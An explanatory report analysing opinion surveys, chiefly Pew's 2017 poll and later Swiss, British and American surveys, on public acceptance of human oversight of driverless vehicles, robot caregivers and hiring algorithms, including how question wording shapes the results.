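# Public acceptance of human oversight of driverless vehicles, robot caregivers and hiring algorithms

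## Three forms of human oversight and three meanings of acceptance

Human oversight of automation means giving a person some role in the work of a machine that could otherwise run by itself. The person may sit behind the wheel of a driverless car, watch a household robot through a camera, or interview job applicants selected by a computer program. Opinion research can show whether these arrangements reassure the public, but not whether they make the machine safer or fairer.

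Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) reports an early poll, conducted in May 2017, that asked 4,135 US adults about several kinds of automation, including driverless vehicles, robot caregivers and hiring algorithms. For each of these three, the poll included a question about a human role, and more people welcomed that role than objected to it. But the three roles differ considerably, and the questions did not all ask for the same kind of answer.

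### The three oversight conditions

For vehicles, the human overseer was a standby driver. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2017) asked people whether they would favour or oppose a rule that driverless vehicles must have "a person in the driver's seat who could take control in an emergency".

Pew described a robot caregiver that would let an older person stay at home instead of moving into assisted living. The robot would do chores, test vital signs, dispense medication, call for help and provide some company. Pew then asked whether people would feel better or worse if a human operator could monitor the situation at all times through a camera on the robot.

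The original hiring scenario had no human involvement. A program scored applicants on their résumés, applications or test results, and the company hired from the top of the ranking. In the amended version, the program did only the initial screening, and the company then interviewed candidates in the traditional way.

| Human role | When the human acts | Where the human is | Whom the role protects |
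|---|---|---|---|
| Standby driver | In an emergency | In the vehicle | Passengers and everyone else on the road |
| Remote monitoring | Continuously, by watching | Elsewhere, behind a camera | The older person at home |
| Interview after initial screening | Once the program has narrowed the field | With the employer | Applicants who got through |

A standby driver protects pedestrians who never agreed to share the street with the car, so people who don't want to ride in one still have a stake in the rule requiring a driver. With a robot caregiver, the person protected is also the person on camera. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward robot caregivers* (2017) refers to the feature as video surveillance, and some people may object to it for that reason. A job applicant is in a weaker position than either the pedestrian or the person receiving care, since the employer chooses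 the software used to judge the applicant. The interview helps only applicants whom the program let through, and everyone else is treated the same as in the original scenario.

It is doubtful whether the interview counts as oversight of the program. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An attentive standby driver meets that definition. The remote operator meets it only if they can act on what the camera shows, and Pew's wording does not mention any means of doing so. An interviewer who sees only the shortlist cannot evaluate the program's rejections.

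The interview's timing also makes it weaker as oversight. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect. For a rejected applicant, the output has taken effect before any interview begins.

### In the loop and on the loop

In its broad sense, "human in the loop" covers any arrangement that gives a person a role in an automated system's decisions, including all of Pew's human roles. In its narrow sense, it means that a person must make or approve each decision. A human "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene, but does not approve each decision. If nobody fills either role, the human is "out of the loop" or "off the loop".

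Definitions of a human "in the loop" differ slightly. Law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They call this definition problematic but use it because most regulators think that way. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, set a stricter standard. They require that a human be able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, though they concede that this is often impossible or undesirable. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, define the roles by authority. The human in the loop keeps the main power to decide, while the human on the loop supervises and can make corrections.

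Under any of these definitions, the standby driver is on the loop, since nobody could approve every small movement of a steering wheel. A remote operator who can intervene is also on the loop, while one who can't is closer to a spectator. Hiring doesn't fit a single category, because a person is in the loop for the final choice among shortlisted candidates but not for the decision to drop the rest.

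Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact way to see the difference. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with what machines can compute. An oracle machine can pause, pass a question to an outside source (the oracle) and carry on with the answer. Here the human plays the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change which outputs remain possible, and the power to stop the machine does not count. The number of real queries then gives three kinds of arrangement:

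- With no real queries, the human can halt the machine but cannot otherwise affect the result. They call this trivial monitoring.
- With exactly one, at the very end, the human's answer becomes the output. This is endpoint action.
- With more than one, and possibly no limit on the number, human and machine pass the work back and forth. This is involved interaction.

Their example is a route planner, which can propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, list several for the driver to choose from, or plan the whole trip with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

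The same count of queries to a human sorts Pew's cases rather well. A standby driver with only an emergency stop would be doing trivial monitoring, as would a remote operator who could only switch the robot off. A driver who takes the wheel does more, and an operator who guides the robot step by step through a difficult task is in an involved interaction. An interviewer choosing from a shortlist resembles a driver choosing from a list of routes, which is endpoint action. When the program dropped an applicant, it did so without querying a human.

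Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, and that frequent queries make the process easier to explain. The drawback is that responsibility for the result becomes harder to assign.

### When a car needs a driver

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The most important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. According to the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, up to Level 2 the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, and the person is not driving, even in the driver's seat.

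According to *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 3 car still needs a driver who is available to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

Pew told its respondents that driverless vehicles can operate on their own without a human driver, which, taken literally, means Level 4 or 5. The person in the driver's seat would then be a backup in a car designed not to need one. But the phrase "could take control in an emergency" also fits a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road the whole time, and a Level 3 driver, who waits for a request to take over. People who favoured the rule may have had any of these roles in mind, though the roles demand very different levels of attention.

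### What "acceptance" can mean

Polls and headlines use "acceptance" to mean at least three things. One is feeling better or worse about an idea, which is what Pew asked about with the robot's camera and the job interview. The answers describe a change in feeling, but not how people felt to begin with. Someone who finds robot caregivers appalling can feel a little better about one with a camera and still not want it. "No difference" is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from someone who was already happy with the robot or from someone whom no safeguard would persuade.

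Willingness to use a technology is a separate meaning of acceptance. Pew asked whether people would want to ride in a driverless vehicle, whether they would be interested in a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and whether they would want to apply for a job where a program made the hiring decisions. It asked each question before mentioning the human role and did not repeat it afterwards. The survey therefore did not measure how many people would refuse a driverless car but ride in one with a standby driver, which is probably the figure a company would most like to have.

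Support for a legal requirement is different again, because it concerns what everybody must do. People may favour requiring a standby driver because they expect to cross the street in front of these cars, or because they dislike the technology and hope the rule will slow it down. Pew asked about a legal requirement only in the case of vehicles, so its vehicle result cannot be ranked against those for robot caregivers and hiring algorithms as if all three measured comfort.

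Academic usage is a little more precise. Baumann and colleagues note that research on technology adoption defines acceptance as the intention or willingness to use, buy or try something, and distinguishes it from trust, which may lead to acceptance. Their survey instead measures how acceptable people find the use of AI in particular kinds of decision. People can judge a practice this way without expecting to use or buy the technology themselves.

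All of this is stated acceptance, or what people say they accept. Uptake is whether they use the service when it is actually offered, with a price, a waiting time and an alternative. People may decline a service they approved of in a poll, or use one they dislike. Applicants who need work will probably apply to a company that screens by algorithm even if they dislike the algorithm, so application numbers are weak evidence that they accept the practice. Robotaxi rides are better evidence, at least where passengers could have taken an ordinary taxi just as easily.

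### How researchers measure it

A probability survey selects people at random, giving everyone in the population a known chance of selection. This lets the pollster calculate how far the result may differ from the true figure by chance alone. For a simple random sample of n people, a share p of whom give a certain answer, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With Pew's full sample of 4,135 and an even split of opinion, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. Pew asked 2,045 people about the robot scenario and the other 2,090 about the hiring scenario, which raises the margin to about 2.2 points. Real margins are somewhat wider because pollsters weight their samples to match the population.

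Many academic surveys use quotas instead. Baumann and colleagues had a survey company recruit Swiss adults to match the population by age, gender and language region. The final samples had 1,514 people in 2022 and 1,488 in 2023. Such a sample can closely resemble the population on the chosen traits but may differ from it on others, such as interest in filling out questionnaires about AI.

A vignette experiment can estimate how a human role affects what people think, which neither kind of survey can do by itself. Researchers write two versions of a short description that differ in one detail, then randomly assign each participant to read one. If half the sample reads about a robot caregiver and the other half reads about the same robot with a remote human monitor, the difference between their average ratings estimates the effect of the monitor.

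Pew's questionnaire also calls its scenarios vignettes, but the survey did not experimentally vary the safeguard. Pew split the sample by which technology people read about, and everyone who read about the robot was asked the question about the camera. Asking people directly whether a safeguard would make them feel better draws their attention to it and somewhat encourages them to say yes.

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, people might choose several times between two taxi services that differ at random in price, waiting time, safety record and whether a standby driver is on board. Because the features vary independently, researchers can compare how often people pick services with and without a given feature. If people choose services with a standby driver 58 per cent of the time and services without one 42 per cent of the time, the standby driver raises the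 chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features. Researchers can compare this with the effect of a lower fare, which makes the method a good way to find out whether people would give anything up for oversight. The choices are hypothetical, however, so the result is still stated acceptance.

### The three technologies in late 2026

All three scenarios now have counterparts in ordinary life, though not always with the human role that Pew described. Robotaxis from companies such as Waymo carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so those rides have no standby driver. People mostly ride in such cars rather than own them. An undated NHTSA page for consumers lists fully self-driving technology as unavailable on vehicles that they can buy. By contrast, remote staff partly operate some home robots, which is a larger role than watching through a camera and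 brings a stranger further into the home. Hiring has stayed closest to the 2017 scenario, with software that screens applicants before an employer decides whom to interview.

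## The 2017 Pew survey of the three conditions

In May 2017 the three technologies were at different stages. Pew Research Center noted at the time that nobody could buy a fully autonomous vehicle and that robot caregivers like the one in its survey were probably many years away, whereas some employers already used algorithms to eliminate applicants automatically. Public awareness had little to do with how close each technology was to use. While 94 per cent of people knew at least a little about efforts to develop driverless vehicles, 65 per cent had heard nothing about robot caregivers and 57 per cent nothing about programs that review job applicants without human involvement. Most respondents therefore answered the questions about robots or hiring based on a paragraph they had just read.

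### The sample

Pew took its sample from the American Trends Panel, a group of adults it had recruited through two large telephone surveys in 2014 and 2015. Members answer an online questionnaire every month, and Pew provides a tablet and a wireless connection to those without internet access. Between 1 and 15 May, 4,135 of the 5,147 members replied, a response rate of 80 per cent. The rate falls to 2.6 per cent when it includes everyone who refused the original phone call, declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

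A low response rate doesn't make the results wrong. Pew weighted the sample to match the population on age, education, race, party affiliation, internet access and several other traits. But weighting can't correct for other differences between the public and people willing to fill in a web questionnaire every month. If those people are more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, Pew will have somewhat underestimated the public's wariness.

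Weighting raises the margin of error for the full sample from 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, so the 4,135 respondents give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,400 people. All of them answered the vehicle questions, but only half answered the caregiver questions and half the hiring questions. Pew's published margin for groups of about that size is 3.7 points, which should roughly apply to the caregiver and hiring results.

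### The questions and the answers

Pew gave people only a one-clause definition of driverless vehicles. Later in the questionnaire, it listed three possible "rules and regulations" for these vehicles in random order, one of which was the standby driver. People could "strongly favor", "favor", "oppose" or "strongly oppose" each rule, with no neutral option.

The caregiver and hiring questions each came after a paragraph describing the scenario and a series of other questions about it. For both, people could answer that the human role would make them feel better, make them feel worse or make no difference.

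| Human role | What Pew measured | Answers | Willing to use the technology as first described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby driver | Support for a rule | 53% strongly favour, 34% favour, 10% oppose, 3% strongly oppose | 44% would ride |
| Remote camera monitoring | Change in feeling | 48% better, 20% worse, 32% no difference | 41% interested, for themselves or a relative |
| Initial screening, then interviews | Change in feeling | 57% better, 17% worse, 25% no difference | 22% would apply |

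The last column comes from questions Pew asked before mentioning the human role. Willingness was higher among men than women for all three technologies, and it rose with education. It was also higher among people who had heard more about the technology. Of those who had heard a lot about driverless vehicles, 57 per cent would ride in one, compared with 23 per cent of those who had heard nothing. For robot caregivers the figures were 70 and 35 per cent. Learning about a technology may make people more willing to use it, or people who like gadgets may read more about them, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

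Two of the conditions changed more than one thing. The caregiver question added both a camera and a human operator, so the 20 per cent who felt worse may have objected to being filmed, to a stranger watching, or to both. Some of them might have welcomed a person who checked the robot's sensor readings without seeing the house.

The hiring question added an interview but also took the final decision away from the program, which is a much bigger change than putting a camera on a robot. It also turned a futuristic scenario into something close to what some employers were already doing. Respondents had first read about a company that hired with no human involvement, so they may have found the ordinary arrangement reassuring by comparison.

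Pew also asked about letting the hiring program use public data about applicants, such as their social media posts. Half the respondents felt worse about the program with this change and 19 per cent felt better, so people weren't just approving any change they were offered. However, the two hiring items came in random order, and anyone who saw the social media item first had an extra reason to find the interview attractive.

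### Why 87, 48 and 57 per cent are not a ranking

The two favourable answers add up to 87 per cent support for the standby driver, compared with 48 per cent for the camera and 57 per cent for the interview. Only the first figure measures support for a rule, so the three figures don't show that Americans want human oversight most in cars and least in care.

The answer options alone account for a good part of the gap. Someone with no strong view of the standby driver had to come down on one side or skip the question, and almost nobody skipped it. With the camera, 32 per cent took the neutral option. A rough way to see the effect is to set the neutral answers aside and look only at people who took a side:

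- Camera: 48 / (48 + 20) = 71 per cent felt better.
- Interview: 57 / (57 + 17) = 77 per cent felt better.
- Standby driver: 87 per cent were in favour, since there were no neutral answers to remove.

The gap between the car and the robot shrinks from 39 points to 16. The smaller figure is only an illustration, because people who chose "no difference" might have split quite differently if Pew had forced them to choose.

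Even the camera and the interview are hard to compare, although both questions measured changes in feeling. The 9-point difference between them is probably too large to be chance. But people were more negative about the hiring program to begin with, so a change had more room to help. Before the change, 67 per cent were worried about the program and 22 per cent enthusiastic, compared with 47 per cent and 44 per cent for the robot. The difference does not show that an interview is a better safeguard than a camera, or even that people think it is.

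The people who ran the survey were not always careful about the distinction. *In the Midst of a Coming Elder Care Shortage* (Lenhart, 2017) quotes Monica Anderson, who wrote the Pew report with Aaron Smith. After describing the camera result, Anderson said that the same thing happened with driverless cars and hiring algorithms, and that people "felt better about the concept" once a human component came in. But Pew hadn't asked whether a human component would make people feel better about driverless cars. *6 key findings on how Americans see the rise of automation* (Pew Research Center, 2017) describes the 87 per cent more accurately, listing it under public support for policies that would "limit the scope" of automation.

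### How much of the vehicle result is about a human

If the 87 per cent is support for a limit, it should be compared with support for the other two limits on Pew's list, neither of which gave anyone a role in operating the vehicle. In the survey, 83 per cent favoured requiring driverless vehicles to travel in dedicated lanes (47 per cent strongly), and 69 per cent favoured keeping them away from certain areas, such as schools (34 per cent strongly).

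So support for the standby driver was only 4 points higher than support for a rule about lanes. Much of the support probably came from a general wish to restrict these vehicles tightly, and people would probably have approved of most sensible-sounding precautions. The earlier questions may have encouraged this. Just before the list of rules, Pew had asked how safe people would feel sharing the road with driverless cars and freight trucks, and whether deaths and injuries would go up or down. About 65 per cent said they would feel unsafe near a driverless truck.

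The 87 per cent support for requiring someone in the driver's seat reflects more than dislike of driverless vehicles. Only 13 per cent of people opposed the rule, while 44 per cent were willing to ride. Even if every opponent was a willing rider, that leaves 31 of the 44 points, so at least 70 per cent of willing riders favoured the rule. By the same reasoning, so did at least two thirds of the 39 per cent who expected driverless vehicles to reduce deaths and injuries. People can evidently believe that the machine will drive more safely than humans do and still want a human there for the exceptions. Pew did find that willing riders were less likely than others to favour the restrictions strongly.

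The rule also conflicts with a benefit that most people expected. Seventy-five per cent of respondents thought driverless vehicles would help elderly and disabled people live more independently. But someone who can't drive can't be the standby driver, so a blind passenger would still need another person in the car. Since 87 per cent supported the rule, at least 62 per cent must have supported it while expecting a benefit that it would greatly reduce. Pew asked about independence only after the list of rules, so many people had probably not thought about it when they judged the standby-driver rule.

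The three oversight questions also left out what the human would cost, although constant monitoring of a camera requires paid staff day and night. Nor did they specify how often a standby driver, a remote operator or an interviewer would catch a mistake. Respondents presumably imagined a human who was alert and knew what to do. Elsewhere in the survey, 62 per cent favoured giving customers the option of paying extra to deal with a human instead of a machine when buying something. This was the closest Pew came to measuring what human involvement was worth to people, but respondents could support the option without being willing to pay extra themselves.

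The survey is a poor basis for forecasting demand because it included no prices and no second question about willingness after the human role came up. Later Pew surveys cannot fill the gap by showing a trend in the vehicle figures. In one of them, Pew warned that changes in question wording prevent direct comparison with 2017.

### Whom the camera reassured

For robot caregivers, Pew published a breakdown that gets a little closer to the question of demand. Among people who were already interested in having one, 65 per cent said that human monitoring would make them feel better. Among those who weren't interested, 36 per cent said so. Weighting each figure by the size of its group gives the overall result:

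0.41 × 65% + 0.59 × 36% = 26.7% + 21.2% ≈ 48%

More than half of the people whom the camera reassured, about 27 out of every 48, had therefore been open to the robot before anyone mentioned a camera. Reassuring them might help a company that sells these robots keep customers, but it wouldn't add many new ones.

The other 21 per cent of the public were uninterested in the robot but felt better about it with a monitor. They are the people who might conceivably want the robot if it had a camera. If they all changed their minds, and nobody who was interested pulled out, interest would rise from 41 to 62 per cent. Anything close to that is unlikely, since many of them may feel better about the robot and still not want it.

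Of the people who wanted the robot, 35 per cent (about 14 per cent of the public) either felt worse about it with a camera or saw no difference. Those who felt worse might decide against a robot that came with a human watcher, unless they could switch the camera off.

### Age

Younger adults were more willing to use all three technologies. Some 51 per cent of people under 50 would ride in a driverless vehicle, compared with 35 per cent of those aged 50 and over. For the other two, Pew published a finer breakdown:

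| Willing to | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a robot caregiver | 46% | 43% | 39% | 37% |
| Apply for a job where a program decides | 37% | 21% | 18% | 13% |

The human role appealed more to older people. Among those aged 65 and over, 55 per cent felt better with the camera, compared with 42 per cent of those aged 18 to 29. Adding interviews to the hiring program made 69 per cent of the oldest group feel better, compared with 57 per cent of all adults.

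Older adults were more reassured by the camera even though they were less interested in the robot, which doesn't fit neatly with the finding that the camera reassured interested people most. Older adults may have pictured themselves alone at home with the robot and found it comforting that somebody would be watching, while younger people may have thought first of surveillance. This is a guess, because Pew didn't ask for reasons. The age gap is also uncertain. Judging by Pew's published margins, only about 230 people aged 18 to 29 answered the camera question, and a gap of 13 points is about the largest that sampling error could plausibly produce.

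### Do the remedies answer the objections?

Before it mentioned any human role, Pew asked people to give, in their own words, the main reason they would or wouldn't use each technology. It then sorted the replies into categories, and a reply could fall into more than one. In Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017), Smith said the common theme in the results was the value people place on human brains at the expense of machines.

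That summary is fair, but people felt that different human qualities were missing in each case, and a given human role supplies only some of them. The last column of the table is an inference from the two sets of answers, since Pew never asked people whether the human role would resolve their own objections.

| Objection | Share of people unwilling to use it | Share of all adults | Does the human role answer it? |
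|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle:** distrust, or giving up control | 42% | 24% | Partly |
| **Vehicle:** safety | 30% | 17% | Yes, if the driver reacts in time |
| **Robot:** no human touch or compassion | 54% | 32% | Hardly |
| **Robot:** mistakes in care | 12% | 7% | Yes, if the operator can act |
| **Hiring:** misses intangible qualities | 41% | 31% | Only for applicants who reach the interview |
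| **Hiring:** too impersonal | 20% | 15% | Only for applicants who reach the interview |

Of the three conditions, requiring a standby driver best matches people's concerns. They feared a machine making life-or-death decisions with nobody able to stop it, and the rule would put someone in the car who could. How well it addresses the loss of control depends on who the standby driver is. A 25-year-old woman told Pew, "I want to be in control". The rule would give her control in her own car, but in a robotaxi with a company employee at the wheel she would still be a passenger. It would do nothing for the man who said "I don't even like being a passenger in a driverful car".

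Owners who had to stay ready to drive in an emergency would also lose much of the benefit that some willing riders expected. Among all willing riders, 15 per cent looked forward to sleeping or getting things done on the way, and 13 per cent thought the trip would be less stressful than driving.

A remote operator would help with the less common objection to the robot caregiver, the worry about mistakes, because they might notice that the robot had handed out the wrong pills. An operator wouldn't give an old person company, and more than four times as many people mentioned the missing human touch. Another 6 per cent of those who didn't want the robot said that care is a job for family and loved ones, which a hired operator wouldn't address either. A family that knows someone is watching might even feel able to visit less often, though Pew has no data on this.

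If the camera helped only with mistakes, it should have reassured about 12 per cent of the people who didn't want the robot, but it reassured 36 per cent. At least two thirds of those it reassured had not named mistakes as a main reason. Many of them probably worried about mistakes too but gave their strongest objection when Pew asked for one. Some may have imagined an operator who talks to the older person, which would be a form of human contact. People also tend to answer favourably when asked directly about a safety feature. Whichever explanation is right, people could feel better about the robot even if the camera didn't address their main reason for refusing it.

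The camera could also take away what attracted some people to the robot. One woman liked it because it would have let her mother stay at home and keep her privacy. Another said it would remove the uncertainty of having a stranger come into the house, but a remote operator would also be a stranger, and would always be present.

In hiring, an interview is a good answer to both main objections for applicants who get one, because the interviewer can notice qualities that a program can't score and the process becomes less impersonal. But the program may well reject applicants whose strengths don't show up on a résumé. Some 58 per cent of respondents thought that programs would do worse than humans at giving a chance to candidates with non-traditional experience. If they are right, much of the damage would happen before any interview.

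Interviews also bring back the human bias that some people hoped the program would reduce. Among those willing to apply, 35 per cent thought a program would be fairer and less biased than a human. A 60-year-old woman in a male-dominated profession expected it to remove some of the personal bias from hiring decisions. For her, that bias starts with the traditional interview, and she may have been among the 17 per cent who felt worse about the program when Pew added one.

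## Later opinion surveys

Pollsters have asked about driverless cars, care robots and hiring software many times since 2017, usually with new questions. Differences between the 2017 and 2026 figures would therefore partly reflect changes in wording, so it is safer to compare answers to the same question at two dates or in two places. On that basis, there is little sign that people want a human role any less, but in some surveys the kind of role they want has changed. In Switzerland, support shifted away from machines that a human checks and towards humans deciding alone. American drivers increasingly prefer cars that assist them while they drive.

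### Job applications

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 December 2022, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Pew asked whether they favoured or opposed employers using AI for various purposes, with "not sure" as an option.

| Employer's use of AI | Oppose | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| Making the final hiring decision | 71% | 7% |
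| Analysing performance to decide whom to fire | 55% | 14% |
| Analysing performance to decide whom to promote | 47% | 22% |
| Reviewing job applications | 41% | 28% |

The questions about firing and promotion described an employer using information that AI had analysed, which leaves room for a human decision. That may be why fewer people objected to these uses than to AI making the final choice.

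The last row is the one to compare with the 2017 survey, in which 57 per cent felt better about a hiring program that did only the initial screening before interviews. Respondents were comparing it with a program that hired by itself, so they could feel better about it and still want neither. When Pew asked about programs reviewing applications without that comparison, only 28 per cent were in favour.

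The two questions differ in other ways, so the drop from 57 to 28 does not measure a change in opinion. In 2022 Pew asked about AI instead of a computer program and did not say that interviews would follow. Nearly a third of respondents also took neither side.

Pew's 2017 survey did not ask whether people would apply for a job if a human had a role in the hiring decision. In 2022 Pew came a little closer, asking about applying to an employer that used AI "to help" in hiring decisions. Of those surveyed, 32 per cent said they would want to apply and 66 per cent said they would not. In 2017, 22 per cent said they would apply where a program decided alone. If the human role implied by "help" explained the whole difference, it would have persuaded 10 per cent of the public to apply, far fewer than the 57 per cent whom it made feel better. The wording and the years differ too much to treat the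 10 points as an estimate, but they illustrate how a human role can reassure many more people than it persuades to apply.

Some 47 per cent of people thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and only 15 per cent thought it would be worse, so their objections were not based on a general belief that humans are fairer. But only 17 per cent expected AI to be better at seeing potential in someone who doesn't quite fit the job description, while 44 per cent expected it to be worse. Among the 79 per cent who considered racial bias in hiring a problem, 53 per cent thought more use of AI would reduce the problem and 13 per cent thought it would make the problem worse. Black adults who saw a problem were more doubtful, with 20 per cent expecting AI to make it worse.

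A person could reasonably want software to apply the same standard to everyone and a human to spot exceptions, including those among applicants the software would reject.

### More human control, less supervised AI

Baumann and colleagues ran two Swiss surveys using the same questions, one before ChatGPT appeared (20 January to 12 February 2022) and one after (26 July to 22 August 2023), each with about 1,500 people. Unlike Pew's 2022 survey, the two together can show whether opinion was changing.

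Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing a job applicant to interview, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. The figures below are weighted averages over all seven.

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% | −1.2 |
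| AI decides, a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% | −3.9 |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% | −1.5 |
| A human alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% | +7.5 |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% | −0.9 |

Whether the demand for humans rose a lot, a little or not at all depends on which answers count as demand:

- Those who wanted a human anywhere in the decision went from 90.1 to 92.2 per cent.
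- Those who wanted a human to make the decision went from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent.
- Those who wanted AI kept out altogether went from 18.0 to 25.5 per cent.
- Those who wanted a human to supervise an AI decision fell from 30.0 to 26.1 per cent.

These results are consistent because supervised AI is in the middle of the scale. As people grow warier, some who previously trusted AI alone move to supervised AI, while some who previously chose supervised AI now want a human to decide. The pattern in the table would result if, out of every 100 people, about 1 moved from AI alone to supervised AI, 5 from supervised AI to human decisions with AI advice, nearly 7 from human decisions with AI advice to humans alone, and one more stopped answering "don't know". No one would have moved more than one step. The real movements may have been different, since Baumann and colleagues did not survey the same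 people twice.

Human oversight in the narrow sense, a human on the loop, was the arrangement that lost the most support. This matters for anyone who reads "the public wants more human oversight" as support for adding a human supervisor to an AI system.

People also became less willing to accept AI decisions. The share of answers rating them "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent. Baumann and colleagues think that news reports about chatbots' mistakes and biases probably contributed, and they show that AI's share of Swiss news coverage roughly tripled. But there is no unexposed group for comparison because the whole country lived through the same events, and two surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in those 17 months.

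#### Choosing whom to interview

The Swiss hiring scenario was "selecting a person for an interview based on their CV", the stage Pew called initial screening. It was the only one of the seven scenarios in which support for AI decisions with a human check rose, from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent. The increase is probably noise, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.8 points with samples of this size, even before allowing for the weighting. Support for human decisions with AI advice fell in the same scenario.

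In both years, hiring was among the decisions for which people were least willing to accept AI. It was one of four, along with medical diagnosis, therapy and prisoner release, for which about 40 per cent of people in 2023 wanted only humans involved.

On the Swiss scale, screening counts as a decision by AI alone if nobody reviews the rejections. On average, fewer than 7 per cent of Swiss answers favoured that arrangement in 2023. Swiss and American opinion may differ, but most of the gap between this figure and Pew's 57 per cent comes from the different alternatives offered in the two questions.

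The change in Switzerland varied across groups. Among people with only a general education, the share wanting a human alone to make a medical diagnosis rose from 17.6 to 30.9 per cent. The share wanting a human alone to decide on ending a therapy rose from 30.2 to 56.5 per cent among French speakers, but only from 28.4 to 31.6 per cent among German speakers. On hiring, by contrast, French speakers' preferences about human control barely changed, and men and women did not differ significantly in either year.

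### Britain, and robots that provide care

British surveys from almost the same period found no such rise in the wish for humans to make decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK adults that the institute conducted with The Alan Turing Institute between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Many of the questions also appeared in the two institutes' November 2022 survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain, which they reported in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023).

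In 2024, 63 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affected their lives. When asked to weigh the accuracy of automated decisions against the ability to explain them, 37 per cent chose the statement that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, while 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. The answers had changed little since 2022. The statement about human decisions was the most popular among people aged 55 and over, whereas those aged 18 to 34 were more willing to trade some accuracy for an explanation.

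The British and Swiss results may differ partly because the British question was about automated decisions in general, while the Swiss questions named particular ones. People can change their minds more easily about a computer ending a patient's therapy than about a general principle. The British item also linked human decisions to explanations, so some people who wanted a human to decide may have chosen another statement.

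In Britain, concern rose about each use of AI covered by both surveys, as did the wish for rules. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable rose from 62 per cent to 72 per cent in 2024. That year, 65 per cent said they would be more comfortable if there were procedures for appealing against AI decisions, which is closer to human oversight. An appeal gives a person a role after the decision, which might suit a rejected job applicant better than an interviewer they never meet. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the changes between surveys as indications only, because the two samples differed in composition and the first left out Northern Ireland.

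The 2024 survey also covered robotic care assistants, which it defined as robots that carry out physical tasks in places such as hospitals and nursing homes. Such places have staff around, unlike the private home in Pew's scenario. Only 24 per cent of people had heard of these robots, compared with 93 per cent for driverless cars. Opinion was almost evenly balanced, with 55 per cent seeing them as beneficial and 58 per cent concerned. In the earlier survey, the perceived benefits had outweighed the concerns.

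When respondents picked their concerns from a list, 82 per cent chose the loss of human interaction and 59 per cent chose safety. The order was the same among Americans who didn't want a robot caregiver in 2017, although far more people mention safety when it is on a list. Over a third thought robots would be more effective than professional carers, and as many thought robots would be less likely to discriminate.

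These figures don't show whether a remote human monitor would help. The institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI as a whole, and its care-robot questions were about benefits and worries. These surveys provide no newer figure to replace Pew's 2017 result for the camera, and its 48 per cent may no longer hold.

### Driverless cars

For cars, there is far more polling and some of it is about human control. Pew returned to the subject between 1 and 7 November 2021 with 10,260 US adults, according to EMARKETER's *Attitudes Toward the Widespread Use of Driverless Cars According to US Adults* (2022). This time Pew Research Center asked whether certain requirements would make the use of driverless cars more acceptable:

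- regular reports on the accidents they caused: 71 per cent said yes
- labels identifying the cars as driverless: 70 per cent
- dedicated lanes: 67 per cent
- someone in the vehicle with a driving licence: 57 per cent

A third of people said that the licence would make no difference. The human requirement was the most popular of three rules in 2017 but the least popular of four in 2021. The 2017 rule required someone in the driver's seat who could take control, whereas the licence-holder in 2021 could be asleep in the back seat, so the drop doesn't mean that people had stopped caring about a human driver. The 2021 result suggests that people see limited value in a qualified human who has no stated job to do.

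Pew changed the wording of its questions, so its surveys cannot show a trend, but AAA, the American motoring association, asks drivers every year whether they trust self-driving vehicles or are afraid to ride in them. According to Kelley Blue Book, 54 per cent were afraid in 2021. Automotive Fleet reported 55 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2023. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* put the figure at about 60 per cent in January 2025. Trust fell from 15 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2024, then rose to 13 per cent in 2025. The 2025 sample had 888 people and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so that rise could be chance.

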